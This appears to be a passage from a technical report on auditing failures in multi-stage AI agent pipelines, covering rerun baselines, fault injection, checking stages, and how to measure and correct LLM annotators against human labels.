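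Cemri and colleagues also had their annotator count failures before and after the repairs. Such counts can show whether a repair removed the failure it targeted, but fewer failures of one type does not necessarily mean more completed tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports, for example, that richer communication protocols reduced communication failures by as much as 15 percentage points in agents that investigate faults in cloud services, but that the agents' invented interpretations of the data required a different repair. If most runs contained both problems, the richer protocols alone would have made few of them succeed.

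### The baseline: running the system again

A repair that rescues failed runs has to be compared with simply trying again. Luan and colleagues made this comparison on the 536 failed runs their annotators had labelled, from three systems attempting the same 200 web tasks. They built a tool that replays a recorded run up to a chosen step, using stored results instead of calling the models and websites again, and then lets the system continue live.

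The targeted method uses fixed rules and a language model to look for a suspicious step, such as a repeated action or a claim that contradicts a tool's result. It then rebuilds the run up to that point and gives the system an instruction suited to the problem. For an agent that keeps repeating itself, for example, the instruction is to take an action that makes progress.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
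|---|---|---|
| Resume at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.3%) |
| Resume at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Start again with a critic's advice | 3 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Start again after self-reflection | 3 | 23 (4.3%) |
| Start again with no advice | 3 | 37 (6.9%) |
| Resume at a suspicious step with an instruction | 1 | 108 (20.1%) |

One targeted repair did almost three times as well as three complete reruns, and the 95 percent intervals (17 to 24 percent and 5 to 9 percent) do not overlap. General advice about the failed answer did not help, which suggests that the location of the problem or the specific instruction mattered. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because the runs that resumed at a random step got no symptom-based instruction. A group given a suitable instruction at the wrong step would have helped to separate them.

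The result is encouraging for audits but doesn't test one directly, because an automatic judge rather than the human panel chose the steps. Four in five failures remained. The comparison also used only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many successful runs the same interventions would have spoiled.

That last omission matters because the systems were very unstable. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed repeat, even though the language model's temperature, which controls randomness, was zero.

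A team that reruns only its failures will therefore see an improvement even when there is none. Suppose the invented pipeline is rerun unchanged on all 200 questions, and it now answers 12 of the 60 it had failed but fails 12 of the 140 it had answered correctly. The score is still 70 percent. A developer who had edited a prompt and rerun only the 60 failures would see 12 new successes and might attribute them to the edit.

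Instability also affects the labels. When the researchers reran failed tasks from the beginning, the same failure recurred in 68 percent of attempts, according to a language-model judge. In the rest, the system succeeded or failed in some other way. An annotator who reads one trace per question may therefore label an error that wouldn't recur on the next run.

A run may count as rescued even if the underlying error was not fixed. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. None of the systems' attempts obtained the weather records. Two of the methods produced answers saying that the rate could not be determined, but an ordinary rerun produced a guess of 30 percent from general knowledge, which was marked correct on the benchmark. Someone should read at least a sample of the rescued traces before counting them as repairs.

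### Adding a fault instead of removing one

Developers can also use fault injection, which means damaging a stage on purpose to see how much worse the final result gets. This requires no human corrections, since a program can insert the same fault into every run.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, gave 120 arithmetic word problems to a pipeline with four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. Each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. They added a false step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output, then compared the results with fault-free runs of the same pipeline. They repeated this with four language models.

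| Model | Correct without the fault | Correct with the fault | Share retained | Share retained when every stage sees the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 0.368 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 0.289 | 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 0.230 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.667 | 0.957 |

The retained share can be misleading on its own. Llama has the highest share, but only because it solved so few problems originally, and its loss of eight problems could be chance. The other three models lost between 43 and 77 of the 120 problems. When the researchers repeated some Qwen3-14B runs unchanged, the results differed by at most four problems, so chance cannot explain losses of that size.

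Bu and colleagues explain recovery by re-derivability, their term for how much of its required information a stage can rebuild from the original problem. A stage that receives only a wrong number has to use it, while a stage that also receives the problem can recalculate the right one. When the researchers gave the problem to only the second stage, Qwen3-14B's retained share rose from 0.368 to 0.762. Giving it to the later stages as well didn't improve the share further. To check that longer prompts weren't responsible, they replaced every word of the problem with a blank, and the share fell to 0.221.

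Giving every stage access to the problem also raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy when there was no fault, from 56.7 to 86.7 percent. In this four-stage pipeline, the study didn't establish that access helped faulty runs more than sound ones, so access may mostly have removed a weakness in the pipeline's design. The study did find a clear difference in a three-stage version, and in one where each stage received all the earlier stages' outputs. In an exploratory comparison, the same model solved 83.3 percent of the problems in a single call, far more than the original four-stage pipeline. Annotators who assign every error to a stage could easily miss that merging the stages might be the best repair.

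The same reasoning helps predict which faults the invented pipeline could correct. Its writing stage receives only the extraction list, so if the list wrongly gives the manufacturer's headcount as 4,120, the writing stage can't recover the true figure. If it also received the documents, it could find the correct figure, 4,610, in the annual report. But if retrieval had missed the annual report, showing the question to every stage would not help, because the question doesn't contain the headcount. Recovery will often be harder in a retrieval pipeline than in this experiment, where each arithmetic problem contains everything needed to solve it.

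Fault injection measures how much later stages depend on a given stage, but not how often that stage fails. The benefit of a repair depends on both. Phi-4's accuracy fell by 64 percentage points when the first stage always failed. If a comparable fault occurred in 5 percent of real runs, preventing it would raise accuracy by only about 3 points. Real faults may also be milder than an explicit wrong answer, which later stages may be especially likely to copy.

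### Stages that check earlier work

If errors survive to the final output, an obvious repair is to add a checking stage or make an existing one stricter. Bu and colleagues found that the value of such a stage depended heavily on whether it had access to the original problem. An inspector with access raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points more than one without it. With the two Qwen models, the inspector without access changed no results.

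A checker must also produce a right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Nilayam and colleagues measured both steps. They counted any changed answer as a detection, so their detection rate includes changes made for no good reason. In debates between three copies of a model, this rate ranged from 1.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems to 21 percent for GPT-4.1 on a mathematics competition.

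The paper emphasises that most of the changed answers were wrong, but this alone doesn't show that checking is harmful, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same. On the mathematics competition, 84 percent of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7 to 45.2 percent over the debate. It started with so many wrong answers that it could fail to correct many of them and still gain from the successful corrections.

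The main danger is that a checker changes right answers to wrong ones. Nilayam and colleagues report that this happened in fewer than 2 percent of changes, but that rate doesn't fit their other figures. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 126 of about 582, and 43 of the new answers were right. If nearly all the changed answers had been wrong to begin with, accuracy would have risen by about seven points. Instead it fell by two points, or about 12 answers, so the model must have lost about 55 right answers while gaining 43. Answers that the grading program could not read may explain some of the losses, but at less than 6 percent of the total, they were too few to explain all 55.

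Auditing failed runs can lead developers to the wrong repair. Suppose they add a checking stage to the invented pipeline, and it corrects 15 of the 60 wrong reports but spoils 14 of the 140 right ones. The number of correct reports barely changes, from 140 to 141. Annotators who read the 59 remaining failures would find that the checker failed to correct an earlier error in 45 of them and introduced an error in the other 14. Because uncorrected errors are much more frequent, the developers might tell the checker to be more suspicious. If it then corrected 20 reports and spoiled 28, the number of correct reports would fall to 132.

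To predict this, the developers could give the checker a mixture of right and wrong reports and count the wrong reports it corrects, the wrong reports that stay wrong, the right reports it keeps and the right reports it spoils. The proportion of right reports should match the real pipeline's, or the developers should reweight the results, because a checker that spoils 10 percent of right reports does much more damage when 90 percent of the reports are right than when half of them are.

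### When counts are enough, and which experiment to run first

Suppose the first error occurs in retrieval in $n_1$ runs and in extraction in $n_2$ runs, and that correcting the faulty stage would make shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of those runs succeed, respectively. If both repairs would take the same effort and work equally well, retrieval should be fixed first when $n_1 r_1 > n_2 r_2$. Ranking the stages by error count gives the same order unless $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ enough to reverse it.

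In the invented pipeline, the counts are 24 for retrieval and 22 for extraction, so retrieval keeps its lead only if its rescue share is more than 92 percent of extraction's. A small difference between those shares could reverse the ranking. In the question-answering system from 2003, the module that chose the expected answer type caused 36.4 percent of the errors, and the third-ranked module caused 8.9 percent. The first would stay ahead of the third unless its rescue share were less than a quarter of the third's. A developer could reasonably act on that gap without an experiment.

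Rescue shares will probably be similar when the stages run in a fixed order and the later ones usually succeed on correct input. They will probably differ when hard questions make several stages fail at once, when later stages can recover lost information, or when one stage has adapted to another's faults, as in the captioning system. A checking stage needs a separate test even if its errors are by far the most frequent, because making it stricter can create new failures.

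The easiest experiment is to rerun the whole test set unchanged. It needs no human corrections, and it shows how large an improvement has to be to be credible. Fault injection needs little more than a short program, so it is a good way to test whether a later stage can recover from a particular error. However, it can't rank repairs without the stages' failure rates.

Stage substitution takes less work than any other direct test of where a repair would help. If the developers have already recorded which document and which extracted line each question requires, a program can supply many of the corrections. Otherwise, they can start with ten failures from each of the two stages with the most errors, which would take about five hours at 15 minutes per correction. Ten failures per stage are too few to distinguish stages with similar rescue shares (the share of failures that succeed after a correction).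 But if only one of ten retrieval failures succeeds, the 95 percent interval for the rescue share is 2 to 40 percent, and the developers have good reason to examine other stages before spending a month on retrieval.

Substitution still measures the effect of a perfect stage rather than the one the developers will build. Once they have a real repair, they need to run the old and new versions several times each on the same fresh questions, including some that the old version answers correctly.

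## Language models as annotators, measured against people

Auditors use language models to label traces mainly because people are slow. At 22 minutes per trace, one person would need about 730 hours to label 2,000 failed runs, and separating two stages with similar error shares can take even longer. An LLM annotator, a language model that applies the same taxonomy and rubric as the human panel, makes samples of that size practical, as it did for MAST. But a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance, so it won't help if the model regularly mistakes retrieval errors for writing errors.

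### How to test an LLM annotator

Auditors test a model annotator by comparing its labels with human labels that were not used to design it. If they adjust a prompt until the model's labels match human labels on 50 traces, they need other human-labelled traces for the test. The model should also have the same rubric as the human annotators. In Beesetty's study, a model agreed with people far more often once it had their exact instructions.

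Category and location need separate scores. In the manufacturer's trace, a model could correctly report a "value taken from the wrong period" but wrongly place it in the writing stage, or it could point to the right line in the extraction list but wrongly call it an "unsupported value". A joint score counts a label only if both parts are right. In *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026), the model QwenLong-L1-32B scored 31.6 percent for location and zero for category when it read software traces step by step.

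Accuracy is a poor measure when most of the correct answers are "no". In a set of 393 MAST traces, Hou and colleagues found that a program that always answered "no" would be right 69.5 percent of the time, more often than any of the eight models in their main comparison. They therefore rely on F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the reference labels it finds). F1 is 0 for the always-"no" program and 1 for a perfect annotator.

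### Finding the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When dataset to test whether a model can find the decisive error in a failed run, the one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts on AI agents divided the 184 failures among themselves. For each failure, one expert named the responsible agent, the faulty step and the reason, and marked any labels they were unsure of. All three discussed the uncertain labels until they agreed, rather than taking a majority vote, and then each expert checked another's labels. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Since only one person labelled each failure at first, the study doesn't show how well a second expert would have done on the whole test.

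The researchers tried three ways of having a model, mostly GPT-4o, find the mistake in a log. The model either read the whole log at once, went step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with 53.5 percent accuracy, and going step by step was best for identifying the step where it happened, with 14.2 percent. Random guessing would have scored about 21 percent for the agent and 12 percent for the step, so the model did much better than chance on the agent but only slightly better on the step.

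Some of the failures came from a hand-built system whose logs had up to 130 steps. All three methods did worst on the longest of these logs, where they found almost none of the decisive steps. The researchers also had the model choose the agent from the whole log and then go through that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy on the hand-built system to 12.3 percent but used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

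Even so, the model could save an annotator some time. When it read a whole log from the hand-built system at once, it chose a step within five steps of the experts' choice in 43 percent of cases, so an annotator could start there and read further if nothing was wrong. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the source of the most decisive errors. Zhang, Yin and colleagues conclude that totals across runs are more useful than the labels for single runs. They may be right, but this result is weak evidence for it, because a program that always blamed the web-browsing agent would have identified the same agent.

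These scores date from 2025, when the strongest models tested were GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1. Hou and colleagues adapted two of the reading methods but used them on TRAIL and MAST, so their results don't include newer Who&When scores.

### Naming and locating every error

The task in TRAIL is broader. The model has to find all the errors in a trace and give the category and location of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the 2025 study by Deshpande and colleagues, got both the category and location right 11 percent of the time. It scored 18.3 percent on the research traces and 5.0 percent on the software traces.

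The length of the traces was part of the problem. The software traces averaged about 617,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by one model's count, and three of the eight models could not process them. On the research traces, OpenAI's o3 located errors about as well as Gemini did (53.5 versus 54.6 percent), but it identified both the category and the location correctly only half as often as Gemini.

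The newer results come from Hou and colleagues, who published EDGE in September 2026. Their method uses the tendency of some kinds of error to follow others. They link category A to category B if A usually comes first and B is more common in traces that contain A. The strength of the link is

$$w = \sqrt{\text{Prec}(A,B) \times \big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\big]}$$

where Prec is the share of traces containing both errors, at different steps, in which A comes first. If A comes first in 80 percent of them, and B occurs in 50 percent of traces with A but 30 percent of those without it, the strength is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. For TRAIL, the method keeps links of at least 0.35.

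The method also keeps a link from error A to error B if the link passes an experiment. A model rewrites the step containing A, the agent continues with the original tool results, and another model call judges whether B has disappeared. The annotator then reads each trace up to twice. For example, after it reports a formatting error, the method can prompt it to look for the context-handling failures that often follow.

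| Model and method | Research: category | Research: location | Research: both | Software: category | Software: location | Software: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Deshpande and colleagues) | 38.9 | 54.6 | 18.3 | 14.8 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Hou and colleagues) | 33.5 | 35.7 | 13.7 | 26.7 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 50.8 | 58.3 | 27.8 | 43.1 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 with EDGE | 53.0 | 58.9 | 36.1 | 63.3 | 10.8 | 1.6 |
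| GPT-oss-120B, step by step with EDGE's links | 35.0 | 59.3 | 10.6 | 35.8 | 52.4 | 9.2 |

The category columns show F1 multiplied by 100, and the others show percentages. The two rows for Gemini 2.5 Pro differ a lot, so small differences between the studies mean little. In the newer study, GPT-5 without EDGE got both parts right on the research traces about twice as often as Gemini.

The gain from EDGE itself is less certain. Hou and colleagues built the links from all the labelled traces, including those they tested on. When they rebuilt the links without 25 test traces, EDGE still raised the joint score for both models they tried, from 3.3 to 7.6 percent for one and from 1.6 to 4.1 percent for the other, but they did not include GPT-5 in this check. Replacing the links with random ones usually lowered category scores on the research traces. On the software traces, however, GPT-oss-120B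 scored higher with random links (35.3 against 30.1), so some of the improvement may come from a second pass over the trace.

GPT-5 was much better at naming errors in software traces than at locating them. GPT-oss-120B, a weaker model, located far more of them by reading the traces step by step, although part of that gain may come from having a chance to report an error at every step. A team with long traces should therefore test different ways of reading them before paying for a stronger model.

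The best joint score on research traces has roughly doubled since 2025, but it is still little more than a third. On software traces it remains below 10 percent. A perfect score isn't a realistic target, since the students who labelled *LongRCA Bench* chose the same step only 40 percent of the time. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so the current gap may be smaller.

### Assigning errors to fixed stages

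Errors should be easier for a model to locate in a pipeline with fixed stages, because each stage has its own output. Leung and colleagues built a classifier for their four-stage retrieval pipeline and compared its labels with their own for 377 errors. The labels matched on the stage for 57.8 percent of the errors and on the error type for 40.3 percent.

The classifier first has a model identify the passages needed to answer the question. Fixed rules then work backwards through the pipeline:

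1. If more than half of those passages reached the generation stage, or if no passage contains the answer, the error belongs to generation.
2. Otherwise, if reranking discarded a needed passage, the error belongs to reranking.
3. Otherwise, a model lists the concepts in the question. If fewer than 80 percent of them appear in the needed passages, the error belongs to chunking.
4. Any remaining error belongs to retrieval.

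A model then chooses the error type ten times, seeing only the information relevant to that stage, and the most frequent answer wins.

A single prompt containing all the information and all 16 error types did much worse, with 41.1 percent agreement on the stage and 31.1 percent on the type. Always answering "retrieval" would have matched people on the stage 42.7 percent of the time. Checking the stages from first to last gave 47.5 percent, but this version did not identify any chunking errors correctly. It judged the passages without seeing how later stages used them, which makes a badly cut passage hard to recognise.

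The 57.8 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.41. It may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose this design for its agreement with the same human labels. Some disagreements result from the rules. If a question needs three passages and only two reach the generation stage, the first rule assigns the error to generation, even if the missing passage contained the answer. Of the 161 errors that people attributed to retrieval, the classifier assigned 40 to generation.

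The researchers still used the classifier to improve the pipeline. They changed how the pipeline split documents and gave the generation stage more passages, and the number of answers marked wrong fell from 832 to 534. They did not test a repair chosen without the classifier, so it is unclear how much its labels contributed to the improvement.

### Agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other

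Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *AlphaDiana*. Their system compares AI agents on questions with checkable answers, and a model labels the errors in incorrect attempts. On 42 attempts and 17 error codes, the model agreed with two human annotators 88.0 percent of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 86.8 percent of the time.

Most codes probably don't apply to most attempts, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. If each annotator applied each code to 15 percent of the attempts, chance agreement would be 74.5 percent. Kappa would then be about 0.53 between the model and the people, and 0.48 between the two people. A sample of 42 attempts is too small to show that the model's slight advantage is real.

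The result suggests that replacing one of these two people with the model would not have made the labels much less consistent. It doesn't show that the labels are right, because the two people may have agreed only moderately with each other. The agreement figure covers error codes but not the step where each error occurred, so it can't be compared directly with the joint scores on TRAIL.

### How labelling mistakes distort frequencies

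An annotator can be right about most traces and still give a badly wrong error rate. Sensitivity is the share of traces with an error that the annotator flags, and specificity is the share of traces without it that the annotator leaves unflagged. If the true rate is *p*, the observed rate is:

$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Suppose 5 percent of traces contain a wrong-period error, and the model has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. It correctly flags 4 percent of all traces and wrongly flags another 4.75 percent, so more than half of its flags are false and the observed error rate is 8.75 percent.

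These mistakes also make real differences look smaller. If a repair halves the true rate to 2.5 percent, the observed rate falls only to 6.9 percent, a drop of about a fifth. They can also reverse the ranking of errors by frequency. With the same sensitivity, an error that occurs in 2 percent of traces and is annotated with 90 percent specificity would have an observed rate of 11.4 percent, while one that occurs in 10 percent of traces and is annotated with 99 percent specificity would have an observed rate of 8.9 percent.

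If the auditors know the sensitivity and specificity, they can recover the true rate with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the wrong-period errors, this gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05. But the result depends heavily on the estimated specificity. An estimate of 93 percent would give a corrected rate of 2.4 percent, and an estimate of 97 percent would give 7.5 percent. Sensitivity is hard to measure for rare errors. A human-labeled sample of 200 traces would contain only about ten wrong-period errors, and if the model found eight of them, the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity would run from 49 to 94 percent.

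### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

It is simpler to measure how often people agree with each machine label and apply those rates to the whole set. Suppose the model labels 2,000 traces and flags 175 for a wrong-period error. People then label a random 200 without seeing the model's answers. The model flagged 18 of these, and people confirm 8. Among the other 182, they find 2 errors that it missed. The corrected total is:

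$$175 \times \frac{8}{18} + 1{,}825 \times \frac{2}{182} \approx 98$$

The estimate comes to 98 of the 2,000 traces, or 4.9 percent. Adding the model's labels to the 200 human labels reduces the margin of error only from about 3 percentage points either way to about 2.5, roughly what the auditors would get from 85 more human labels. Having people read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged traces would reduce it to about 2.1 points.

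The same method works for several stages. The table shows it applied to the counts from Leung and colleagues, whose classifier labelled all 832 answers that had been marked wrong.

| Stage | People, 377 errors | Classifier, same 377 | Classifier, all 832 | Corrected, all 832 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 77 (20%) | 83 (22%) | 239 (29%) | 197 (24%) |
| Retrieval | 161 (43%) | 127 (34%) | 262 (31%) | 349 (42%) |
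| Reranking | 46 (12%) | 45 (12%) | 59 (7%) | 85 (10%) |
| Generation | 93 (25%) | 122 (32%) | 272 (33%) | 201 (24%) |

Generation is narrowly the most common source of error in the uncorrected counts for all 832 answers, but retrieval is well ahead after the correction. For example, of the 122 errors that the classifier attributed to generation and people also labeled, people attributed 40 to retrieval. The correction therefore moves the same proportion of the 272 generation errors the classifier found in all 832 answers, or about 89, to retrieval.

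This assumes that the cases people labelled are typical of other cases with the same machine label. It also ignores the roughly 7 percent of apparent errors that people rejected. The machine labels hardly improve precision because they predict the human labels too weakly. The margin of error for retrieval's share is about ±5 percentage points with or without them.

Auditors need a new human-annotated sample whenever they change the pipeline, the annotating model or the type of task. GPT-5's location score on TRAIL was 58 percent for research traces and 5 percent for software traces, so a correction measured on one kind of trace could be badly wrong for another.

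### Taxonomies written by models

Models can also write the error categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, July 2026) introduced AdaMAST, which builds a taxonomy from an agent system's own traces without human labels. A model looks for recurring failures and proposes codes under three headings: the system as a whole, the roles of its agents, and the subject matter. It then removes duplicate codes and those without evidence. One resulting code describes a coordinator that combines conflicting answers from different agents.

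Four model annotators then test the taxonomy on five traces that were not used to write it. They look for errors separately, agree on which ones to keep, sort them under the three headings and assign codes. The taxonomy passes if their average kappa for the broad area of failure is at least 0.75 and the codes cover enough of the errors. Otherwise, the system merges, adds or relabels codes and repeats the test on five more traces, for up to five rounds.

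A taxonomy could pass this test partly by luck, since each round is small and the process stops at the first success. The annotators also decide together which errors exist before they classify them, so the kappa doesn't measure how often they would find the same errors independently. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues acknowledge that passing shows only that annotators can apply the codes consistently, not that the codes are correct.

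When a panel of models used AdaMAST's taxonomy, its labels for the broad area of failure agreed with those of TRAIL's human experts at a kappa of 0.682. When it used TRAIL's hand-written taxonomy, the kappa was 0.516. Agreement with experts is much better evidence than agreement among the models, and it suggests that models can write categories that other models apply well. It doesn't show whether people would find the categories clearer, or whether the models would match experts on individual codes.

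Researchers can also test whether a taxonomy helps an agent solve tasks. A coding agent that checked its work against AdaMAST's codes solved 70 percent of a set of software tasks. It solved 68 percent with the fixed MAST taxonomy and 60 percent with free-text reflection. Named categories seem to have helped, but the results for the two taxonomies differed by one task in 50.

### Why models can agree and still be wrong

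Different models learn from similar text, and an audit usually gives them the same rubric, so they can make the same mistake. Copies of one model are even more likely to. Leung and colleagues had a model choose the error type for each case ten times. At least nine choices matched in 65 percent of cases, but the final choice agreed with people only 40 percent of the time. If the cases people labelled are typical, then in at least a quarter of all cases the model chose the same type at least nine times and people rejected it.

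Nearly all the models tested on TRAIL had an F1 of zero for context-handling failures, in which an agent loses track of earlier information or instructions. If the models overlooked these failures, a panel of them would have agreed almost perfectly that there were none.

Shankar goes further in arguing for human review. People in the criteria-drift study worked out their standards partly by grading, so if a model writes the taxonomy for them, they lose the work that would have helped them discover what they wanted. In the invented pipeline, for example, four models might agree that a headcount from 30 June is acceptable as a year-end figure. Their agreement is no evidence that it is, because that depends on what the readers of the reports need.

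Models may still help despite this objection. A model may notice a rare pattern across hundreds of traces that a person would miss after reading 30. It is safer to ask for its suggestions after people have written their own notes, as Husain and Shankar recommend, and to have people check the traces behind each proposed category.

### Dividing the work between people and models

An LLM annotator would save little time on the 60 failures in the invented pipeline. People would have to label most of them to check whether the model was accurate enough, and one person can label all 60 in 22 hours.

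With 2,000 failures, a model could save a lot of work. People would first read enough traces to write and test the rubric, and the model would then label the full set. One person would label about 200 of the same traces without seeing the model's answers, which would take about 73 hours. The auditors would use the human labels to correct the model's totals. To report how consistently people apply the rubric, they would also need a second person to label some of the 200.

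The auditors could use the remaining machine labels to find examples. A developer working on the extraction prompt might ask for every trace flagged as "value taken from the wrong period". Even if more than half of the flags were false, the developer would find real cases much faster than by opening traces at random. Missed errors matter less here than in a count, unless the model consistently misses one kind, such as errors in tables. People should therefore keep reading some unflagged traces.
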